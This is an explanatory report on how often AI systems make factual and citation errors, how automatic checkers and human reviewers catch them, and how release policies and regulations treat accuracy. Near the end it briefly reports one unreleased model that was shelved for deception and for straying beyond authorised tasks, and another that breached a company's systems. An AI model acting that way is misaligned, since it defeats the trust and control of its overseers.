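| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate, but the model's error rate in programming was slightly higher with search, as was GPT-5.2's in law. The averages also combine a rate per answer for programming with rates per claim for the other fields, so the medical row is more useful to a hospital than the average.

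Search was much better at preventing faulty references than unsupported claims. On the research questions, it lowered the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share not supported by the source from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported claims only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A reader who checks only that the links work will miss most of the errors that remain. Fan and colleagues attribute some of the unsupported claims to PDFs, which the models could find but not open.

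Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation, because the model's input includes its earlier answers along with the new question.

The questions are weighted towards obscure facts and the models date from 2025, so these rates do not estimate how often a current product is wrong in ordinary use. The grader also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten answers, all about research papers, its judgments matched people's 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgments about support.

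### Audits of citations

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the source exists, and general-purpose chatbots still cite some that don't. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026), five medical students each asked ChatGPT for references on the same 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines. They did this in early 2026, with web search available. Of the 2,736 references ChatGPT gave, 7.1% were fabricated and 49.3% were correct in every detail. Only 8% of the answers had a completely correct list.

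The 7.1% may be slightly too high, because a real study missing from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, counted as fabricated. In the 49.3%, a wrong page number counts the same as a wrong title, so a patient reader could still find the right paper from many of the faulty references. However, Bernstein and colleagues did not test whether the papers supported the advice, and some correctly cited papers may not have supported it.

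The share of citations that readers can verify varies greatly by product. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, while 13 of DeepSeek's 39 were fabricated. Gemini 2.5 Pro fabricated none, but 34 of its 40 were mentions of guidelines too vague to look up, so its fabrication rate of zero is of little use to a reader who wants to check its answers.

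Newer models have not always cited sources more accurately. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT models. They measured the share of citations that matched no real case or combined the name of one case with the reference of another. This share fell from around 25% in the GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% in a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% in GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

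Many of these errors reach the courts. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The count depends on how many people use AI and how many judges notice the errors, so it is a poor measure of any model's error rate.

Fabricated references have also entered the literature that retrieval systems search. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports on an audit in *The Lancet*, in which Columbia University researchers used software to check 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The software was right about 91% of the references it flagged as fabricated. The researchers did not estimate how many it missed, according to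 Practical Neurology, so the true number could be higher. They also could not establish the cause, which may include careless use of AI and companies that sell fake papers. Whatever the cause, a medical RAG system can summarise such a paper faithfully and still pass on a claim supported only by a fabricated reference.

### Kinds of automatic checker

An entailment model is a fairly small model that takes a passage and a claim and classifies whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, if a passage from a database gives the Eiffel Tower's construction dates as 1887 to 1889, it contradicts the claim that the tower was built in 1950, but neither supports nor contradicts the claim that it was designed in a hurry.

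A large model can also check answers. It can read longer documents and search for more evidence, but it costs more and takes longer. *Token-Level Truth*, by developers of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, gives times of two to five seconds per answer for a large model and about a tenth of a second for HaluGate, the developers' own checker.

HaluGate, a token-level detector, marks the individual words in an answer that its sources don't support. A small model first classifies whether the question calls for facts, so that requests for poems, for example, skip the check. A second model takes the source, the question and the answer, and gives each token in the answer a score for being unsupported. The software joins neighbouring tokens that score above a cutoff, 0.8 by default, into phrases. An entailment model then compares each phrase with the source and drops the flag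 if the source supports it. The operator can log the result, add a warning or block the answer.

vLLM reports that the detector alone misses nearly half of all hallucinations and that a third of its flags are false. The entailment model can remove false flags, but it examines only flagged phrases, so it can't recover the hallucinations the detector missed. HaluGate also needs a source to check the answer against. If the generative model answers from memory, HaluGate can only label the answer as unverified.

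Formal logic offers a stricter check for subjects with written rules, and Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks work this way. Software translates a policy document into logical rules, and people review the translation. The software then translates each answer into the same terms, and a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of rules, checks whether the answer is consistent with the rules. Suppose a hospital's rules forbid giving a penicillin to anyone with a penicillin allergy and classify amoxicillin as a penicillin. The solver can then prove that an answer recommending amoxicillin for a patient with that allergy breaks the rules.

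The proof covers only what someone has written down. If the rules don't list amoxicillin as a penicillin, the solver can't detect errors that depend on that fact. It also can't check whether the patient's record is right, and a mistake in translating the answer can lead it to prove a statement the model never wrote. This kind of check suits eligibility rules and dose limits much better than a summary of a patient's history.

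Citation checkers can catch more errors when they are able to search case law. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from court briefs, mostly from before 2022, and tested several checkers that could search CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions. One built on GPT-5 caught 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 caught 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Without the search tools, GPT-5 caught 58.2%.

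The GPT-5 checker caught 95% of altered quotations and 83% of misrepresented holdings, but only 53% of wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Missing documents also caused false alarms. Of 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find, a checker built on Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as fake and the GPT-5 checker flagged 25%. A hospital's checker could likewise flag a true statement as false if its source is a scanned letter that the software can't read.

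### Working out what a checker achieves

Suppose a system produces 10,000 answers and 3% of them, or 300, contain an unsupported claim. A checker with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, meaning that it flags 80% of the bad answers and passes 95% of the good ones, gives these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an unsupported claim | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Fully supported | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
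| Total | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

If the system blocks the 725 flagged answers, 60 of the 9,275 that get through are bad, or about 0.65%. That is less than a quarter of the error rate without the checker, and it would meet a hospital's limit of 1% but not a limit of 0.4%. Two thirds of the blocked answers were fine.

Real checkers can raise many more false alarms. In Liu and colleagues' data, the GPT-5 checker flagged roughly 40% of the correct citations and the Opus 4.8 checker about 6%, if each false alarm concerned a different correct citation. About a quarter of the citations in that data were wrong, far more than in most documents. At these rates, in a set of 10,000 citations of which 3% were wrong, the GPT-5 checker would catch about 253 of the 300 errors and flag about 3,900 correct citations, so only one flag in 16 would be right. The Opus 4.8 checker would catch about 188 errors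 and flag about 620 correct citations.

Most checkers produce a score, and the operator chooses the cutoff above which an answer is flagged. The next table shows three cutoffs for a hypothetical checker.

| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Good answers flagged (of 9,700) | Bad answers missed (of 300) | Bad share of unflagged answers | The same if 10% of answers are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
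| High | 50% | 99% | 97 | 150 | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| Middle | 80% | 95% | 485 | 60 | 0.65% | 2.3% |
| Low | 95% | 80% | 1,940 | 15 | 0.19% | 0.7% |

If the hospital's limit is 1%, the middle cutoff is good enough when 3% of the answers are bad, but only the low cutoff is when 10% are bad. If fewer than 1% are bad before checking, the hospital could meet its limit without a checker. Choosing a cutoff therefore requires knowing the system's error rate and the checker's sensitivity and specificity at each setting, and a cutoff of 0.8 on a checker's own scale doesn't provide any of these numbers.

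The choice also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Moving from the middle cutoff to the low one catches 45 more bad answers but flags 1,455 more good ones, or about 32 false alarms for each extra catch. The low cutoff is well worth using if the bad answers contain wrong doses and the false alarms only make a nurse recheck the chart, but not if the errors are trivial.

This assumes that the checker catches 80% of the errors this particular system makes. Suppose the hospital measured the 80% on planted errors, and the system and the checker tend to misread the same difficult passages. If 100 of the 300 bad answers come from such passages and the checker catches only 20% of those, it catches 180 bad answers instead of 240. The 120 it misses make up 1.3% of the unflagged answers, so the system fails the 1% limit even though the checker still catches 80% of the planted errors.

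A second checker may help less than expected, because graders often share mistakes. If it has the same sensitivity as the first and its errors are independent, it would catch 48 of the 60 bad answers that the first one missed. If it misses the same bad answers as the first, it would catch none of the 60. In either case, if their false alarms are independent, the two checkers together would flag about 946 good answers, up from 485 with one checker.

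Using a checker from another company doesn't remove errors that come from a shared source. In the abortion example, any checker that reads *Reynolds* will find support for the undue burden test. Likewise, any checker that reads a false entry in a patient's record will find support for the false claim. Where a second source exists, such as a pharmacy's dispensing list or a citator, comparing the claim with it can catch errors that more checks against the first source would miss. The shared errors that remain are all among the unflagged answers, so people need to read a sample of those.

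## Human review before an answer is used

The standard reassurance about AI scribes is that a clinician signs every note. In *One note in three*, 31.3% of the 565 notes contained at least one confirmed error that a clinician would have to catch. The share falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded, since a scribe connected to the patient's record might have got those right. A signature shows only that someone approved the text, yet hospitals, law firms and prosecutors all rely on this safeguard.

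### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer finds an error by noticing that the text conflicts with something else, such as the patient's record, a recording or the reviewer's own memory. Two of the three scribes in that audit wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. During one call, the clinician said that an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible, and the note still described the rash under physical examination. The clinician who took the call could catch this from memory, but a colleague reading the note a month later would need the recording.

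Reviewers also need time. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and other healthcare, covers simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. If a clinic allows only one minute, clinicians will sign drafts without checking them much.

Expertise helps, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the last 40 mammograms.

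| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, although they could see the images themselves.

An expert who has the record and enough time may still not look for an error without a reason to suspect one. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, so reviewers may be least critical when a check would be most useful. Asking the model to explain its answer does not reliably solve this problem. DHInsights reports on a study in which doctors and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from images, and adding an explanation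 to the AI's prediction may have done more harm than good in some situations.

### How many errors reviewers catch

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. In summer 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and all could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

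Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 8 to 20). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

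The trial compared flawed advice with correct advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it is, because wrong AI recommendations pushed their accuracy well below their baseline.

Most reviewers edit a draft instead of making a diagnosis. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary-care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained planted errors. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. In an earlier example, a hospital's summaries contained 60 serious invented details a month, and reviewers missed 24. If those reviewers caught errors at the same rate as these doctors, they would miss 40 to 45.

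The doctors caught omissions about as often as wrong statements. This is slightly surprising, because a reader has to notice that something is missing, and *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify. Automatic graders are much worse at finding omissions than false statements, so human reviewers may add most by catching omissions.

Other studies found much higher catch rates. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings that a machine had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, so they presumably caught the rest. In notes transcribed by speech recognition software, human review cut the share with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of about seven-eighths. The 7.8% matches Zhou and colleagues' study of dictated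 notes, in which a professional corrected each note before the physician signed it, a step that few clinics provide for AI drafts.

These catch rates range from about 25% to almost 90%, depending on the task and the working conditions, so a hospital can't simply use a rate from a published study. It can't get one by asking its own doctors either, because they can report only the errors they notice. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for errors. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of the rated notes, but that figure doesn't show how many omissions they missed.

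### When errors become rare

Errors were common in these experiments. Half of the flawed group's recommendations in Pakistan were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 mammogram suggestions. But if a system makes a serious error in one letter out of 1,000, a reviewer may go weeks without seeing one. Each check that finds nothing makes the next seem less worthwhile, and reviewers get little practice at recognising errors. Those who skip the checks finish earlier, usually with no visible consequences. Dratsch and colleagues used this effect on a small scale when they made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. None of these experiments tested an error rate as low as 1%, so it is unclear how far vigilance would fall.

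Lower vigilance among reviewers can cancel only part of a large improvement in the model. Suppose the share of summaries with a serious error falls from 10% to 1%, while the share of those errors that reviewers miss rises from 40% to 80%. In 10,000 summaries, the number of serious errors that get through falls from 400 to 80, which is a fivefold improvement instead of a tenfold one. The missed share can't exceed 100%, so it can rise at most 2.5 times from 40%. If the model's error rate falls by more than a factor of 2.5, fewer errors will get through however careless the reviewers become.

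The cost of each error caught rises much faster:

**review time per error caught = time per document / (error rate × catch rate)**

In the earlier example, reviewers spent four minutes on each of a clinic's letters. Suppose they catch 60% of serious errors. If one letter in ten contains a serious error, each catch takes 67 minutes of review. If one in 1,000 does, each catch takes 111 hours, or 222 hours if the catch rate also falls to 30%. A manager therefore can't tell from the model's error rate alone whether the review is worth paying for.

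### Measuring the catch rate

A hospital can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting errors in drafts:

1. Collect errors that the system has made, grade them by severity, and copy them into drafts that physicians have already checked.
2. Confirm that each planted omission is really an omission. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, only 71 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely from a note passed the researchers' checks, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.
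3. Add the test drafts to the reviewers' ordinary queue. Tell reviewers that tests happen, but not when.
4. Have software stop each test draft after the reviewer signs it, so that no planted error reaches a patient's record.
5. Count an error as caught only if the reviewer corrected it. Also count the correct statements that reviewers changed into wrong ones.
6. Report the catch rate separately for each grade of severity, with an interval.

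A hospital that produces 10,000 summaries a month could plant an error in one of every 200 to test its reviewers, which would give it 100 test cases in two months. If reviewers caught 60 of the 100, the 95% interval for their catch rate would run from about 50% to 69%. Planting an error in one of every ten summaries would give 100 test cases in about three days, but reviewers would soon learn to expect errors, and the measured catch rate would probably be too high.

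Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than new ones, so it helps to have a second way to estimate the catch rate. Two people can review the same drafts without seeing each other's corrections. Suppose the first finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 18 of the second's 24, which suggests a catch rate of 75% and a total of 40 errors (30 divided by 0.75). Together they found 36, so about four remain. This calculation assumes the two reviewers miss errors independently. But the same errors are likely to be hard for both, so the true total is probably higher and the true catch rate lower.

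### When checking costs more than the tool saves

Review also uses up some of the time that the tool was supposed to save. For each document, the saving is:

**time saved = time to write it unaided − reading time − (claims × checking time per claim) − (share needing correction × correction time)**

Suppose a doctor needs 15 minutes to write a discharge summary. Reading a draft takes one minute, and 40% of drafts need a five-minute correction, which adds an average of two minutes per draft. Each draft contains 30 claims.

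| Time to check one claim | Total time with the tool | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 8 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 20 seconds | 13 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 24 seconds | 15 minutes | None |
| 30 seconds | 18 minutes | −3 minutes |

A more accurate model would change these results only a little. If no draft ever needed correcting, the doctor would save another two minutes but would still have to check 30 claims to find that out. Checking fewer claims saves much more time, but it is safe only if someone has measured where the model makes errors. If nearly all the serious errors are in eight claims about drugs, allergies and diagnoses, checking those at 30 seconds each takes four minutes, and the tool saves eight minutes.

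Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients suggest that the time saved can be very small. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so there were four unneeded drafts for each reply. If staff spent five seconds glancing at each unneeded draft, they would lose the whole 20 seconds.

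Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than they would need to write the reply. The researchers analysed 146,000 conversations and compared AI drafts with real replies, a less direct method than timing doctors at work. The underlying paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), explains that heavy editing defeats the purpose of the tool, while sending a poor draft unedited puts the patient at risk. Doctors' impressions are a poor guide to whether drafts save time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts had reduced their burden.

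### False citations in court

Courts provide a good test of human review because the most basic check is easy. A lawyer can usually find out whether a cited case exists by looking it up, and an opponent with every reason to find mistakes will read the filing.

Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that on 21 April 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, recorded her decision to continue prosecuting a boy for something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. The record cited a 2024 appeal decision, *R v J*, three times. Six days later, a Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to prosecute. The CPS disclosed the record on 7 October, and the boy's lawyers found that *R v J* did not exist. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The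 boy's lawyers argued that *R v JTB* did not contain the legal propositions she had attributed to *R v J*.

The High Court gave judgment on 29 October (EWHC 2778 (Admin) of 2026). It called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome. According to Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, the boy's barrister accepted that the issue was whether the principles in the record were wrong in law, and the judges found that they were not.

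The judgment does not mention AI, but *The Guardian* reported on 3 November that it understood the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. The CPS told the newspaper that its policy requires human checks for accuracy. Despite this policy and a second prosecutor's approval, the false citation stayed in the record for more than five months. The Chief Crown Prosecutor may have reviewed the decision without looking up the cases behind it, an easy mistake when a signature covers a whole document. The boy's lawyers had more reason to look them up. Earlier in 2026, the CPS had also admitted citing false cases in an extradition appeal, two of them according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026).

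Matthew Lee, a London barrister, counts such incidents in the UK. He knew of two or three in February 2025. His list had 76 entries by early September 2026, according to *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, and 100 by 28 October. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), Lee provisionally attributes 64% of the entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers or law firms, with the rest mixed or unclear. The list includes suspected and disputed incidents, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports a narrower count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. In one, a £16 million dispute between two oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI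 had invented.

None of these counts gives a catch rate, because they leave out false citations that lawyers catch before filing and those that nobody notices. Lee also thinks that many incidents remain hidden because lower courts often don't publish their decisions.

In *Ayinde*, a June 2025 judgment, the High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even if someone else did the research. According to Bot Mutiny, Dame Victoria Sharp, then head of the King's Bench Division, warned of penalties for misusing AI, from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings or a report to the police. The court also urged the professional bodies for barristers and solicitors to consider further steps urgently. Enforcement has been uneven. In the prosecutor's case, the court did not indicate that it would take any action, while the CPS carried out an internal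 review and told staff to cite case law from trusted legal sources.

Lawyers already had a duty to be accurate, and the new warnings do not give them more time or a better reason to doubt a particular citation. Some of the work of checking falls on opponents. Lee told *The Guardian*, in comments quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), that barristers now have to spend time checking whether authorities in other people's papers are real. If lawyers miss errors that they could find with a simple search and that a court could punish them for, a hospital shouldn't assume that its doctors will catch errors that take longer to find.

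### Directing reviewers to flagged claims

Reviewers may do poorly when they have to doubt every answer, and much better when software flags which answers to check. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers produced each rating by averaging the ratings of three models from different families.

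The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. This is good evidence that warnings help, but the benefit could be small. The physicians received both cues together, so we can't tell from the trial how much the traffic light contributed. Half of the cases contained errors, so the results may not predict well how physicians would respond to a light that is almost always green.

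Flags can save a lot of time even if reviewers still miss errors. The checker in the earlier example flagged 725 of 10,000 answers, including 240 of the 300 bad ones. At four minutes each, reading the flagged answers takes 48 hours, compared with 667 hours for all 10,000. A third of the flagged answers are bad, so reviewers will find errors often enough to stay alert. If they read everything and catch a third of the errors, 200 bad answers get through. If they read only the flagged answers and catch half of the errors there, 180 get through, 60 missed by the checker and 120 by the reviewers. To meet a 1% limit on bad answers, the reviewers would have to catch at least 200 of the 240 flagged errors, or 83%.

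A clinic that knows where errors cluster can tell reviewers where to look, even without a checker. In *One note in three*, errors were concentrated in allergies and medication, invented patient identities, and examinations recorded for telephone consultations. Reviewers could check the allergies and medication in every note, and ordinary software could fill in the patient's identity from the record and block the examination section for telephone calls.

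The main danger of flags is that reviewers may treat an unflagged answer as safe. A hospital can check for this by planting some of its test errors in unflagged drafts. Flags are also weakest for omissions. The best methods in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* first list the facts in a transcript and then look for each one in the note. One of them flagged 24.6% of the notes with a planted omission and 2.7% of the complete notes. Another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. Even with the second method, a reviewer who read only the flagged notes would miss almost two thirds of the notes with omissions.

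## Release, restriction and withdrawal

A hospital can decide whether to release a system to its staff once it has set a tolerance for errors and measured how often the system makes them and how often reviewers catch them. By then, the company that built the underlying model has already decided to release it, on different grounds.

### What can stop a laboratory's release

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published a policy on the most severe risks from their models. METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, found that every policy in its original 2024 study used capability thresholds. A company names a capability a model might develop, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and states what protections are needed if the model develops it. These thresholds cannot detect a tendency to get facts wrong, because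 that is a weakness rather than a capability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches the "High" level in one of them, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concern weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine learning research and misalignment.

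None of these policies sets a limit on factual error as a condition of release. Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model is acceptable to deploy if it reaches none of the thresholds, so a model that gets one drug dose in five wrong could qualify. *The Frontier Safety Framework*, a company web page about the policy, describes the policy as ensuring that the company's most advanced models "remain reliable", which a buyer could easily misread as a promise of accuracy.

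OpenAI's criteria for choosing what to track help explain the omission. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A wrong dose is plausible and measurable, but it usually hurts one patient, and doctors and websites gave wrong doses long before 2021. Taken together, such errors could be severe. If a model answered 100 million medical questions a week and one answer in a million led to a death or grave injury, 5,200 people a year would be harmed, which is within the "thousands" that OpenAI counts as severe. Factual error would still not be new. OpenAI used the same criteria to remove persuasion from the framework in 2025, and said that it would handle that risk by other means.

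Leaving factual error out of a policy about catastrophes is defensible, because it is a separate concern. But a model's clearance under such a policy gives a hospital no information about how often the model makes factual errors.

Laboratories report factual errors mostly in system cards and launch posts, as OpenAI did with the GPT-6 Astra hallucination figure that it revised twice. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important safety points about Astra's launch, and factual error is not among them. The list includes cyberattacks, attempts to bypass safeguards, alignment and monitoring. It also mentions an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

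Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. These are failures of honesty and control, so the decision is not evidence that OpenAI would shelve a model for being wrong too often.

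OpenAI may have an unpublished release standard for factual error. The alignment standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed is not one of the capability thresholds in the 2025 framework, so OpenAI does apply release standards beyond those thresholds. Anthropic (2026) likewise notes that it can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but buyers cannot rely on standards that a developer has not published.

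Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after one of its unreleased models had breached another company's systems. Cybersecurity prompted that revision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company manages systemic risks under EU rules, and its risk tiers cover cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A later version may include a condition on factual errors, but nothing in either document indicates that it will.

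### Usage policies and the GPT-5.5 Instant launch

Laboratories deal with high-stakes errors mainly by restricting how customers may use a model. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have banned tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. When a product gives consumers advice in certain fields, including law, healthcare, insurance and finance, Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified professional to review the output first and the business to disclose that it uses AI. These requirements apply only to output that reaches consumers, so they don't cover a tool that one business supplies for another's staff.

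These rules require a check on every answer but set no standard for how thorough the check must be. A clinic could comply by having a doctor approve forty letters in ten minutes. Requiring a professional to be involved is therefore a weak safeguard unless somebody measures how many errors that professional catches.

The same companies advertise their models' accuracy in these fields. The figure of 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on high-stakes prompts comes from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), the launch post for a model that became ChatGPT's default in May. OpenAI made the model available to all ChatGPT users from launch day. The post uses factuality as a selling point but does not indicate that it was a condition of release.

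The post gives only a relative figure and leaves unclear whether the 52.5% fall was in the number of false claims or in the share of claims that were false. The difference matters because OpenAI had made the answers shorter. In one example, about a talkative colleague, the new model used 30.2% fewer words than the old one. If its answers to high-stakes prompts shrank as much, and the number of claims fell in proportion, a 52.5% fall in the number of false claims would mean a fall of only about 32% in the share of claims that were false.

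In another example from the post, GPT-5.5 Instant first responds that a user's algebra is correct, then checks it, finds a mistake and ends with the right solution. OpenAI reasonably prefers this answer to the old model's because it corrects itself. But a hurried reader might stop after the first line, and in a clinic that line could wrongly confirm a dose.

*OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that responses with at least one factual error were about 68% less common with an updated GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant. This figure concerns responses, whereas the previous one concerns claims, so the two can't be combined to conclude that errors had fallen by 85% since the spring.

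Length could explain part of the second figure too, since OpenAI had tuned the update for shorter, more direct answers. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, 9.6% of ten-claim responses contain an error, compared with 4.9% of five-claim responses. Halving the number of claims would therefore cut the share of responses with errors by about 49%, even if the error rate per claim stayed the same.

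### Official rules

Three sets of official rules come closest to requiring factual accuracy.

| Rules | Who must comply | What they require | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | An appropriate level of accuracy, stated in the instructions for use | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| US medical device law | Makers of software that counts as a medical device | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use | Already in force |
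| US federal purchasing rules | Vendors of language models to federal agencies | Truthful answers to factual questions, with uncertainty acknowledged | Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures |

The duties in Article 15 of the EU AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Providers will have to give high-risk systems a level of accuracy appropriate to their purpose, maintain it throughout the systems' life, and state both the level and the metric used to measure it. This should help buyers, who can then ask whether "99%" refers to claims or to whole summaries. The Act sets no minimum level, so a provider could state a poor result and argue that it was appropriate.

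Much high-stakes writing falls outside the Act's high-risk category. A system that helps a judge research the law is high-risk, but one that helps a barrister is not. Systems for credit scoring and for the triage of emergency patients are also high-risk. Whether a program that summarises patients' records is high-risk depends largely on whether it counts as a medical device and in which class. Organisations that use a high-risk system will have to monitor it, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk, they will have to suspend it and inform the provider.

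The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software according to its intended use. A product sold to diagnose disease is probably a medical device, but a general chatbot does not become one just because people ask it about their symptoms. In November 2024 the FDA asked outside advisers to discuss devices built on generative models. Its briefing paper described hallucination as a risk to manage through testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The FDA has not set a maximum hallucination rate, so each manufacturer has to justify a figure for its product's intended use.

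US law also exempts some software that advises clinicians. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Lawmakers wrote this exemption in 2016 with simpler programs in mind, and the automation-bias trial in Pakistan has since cast doubt on its assumption about human review.

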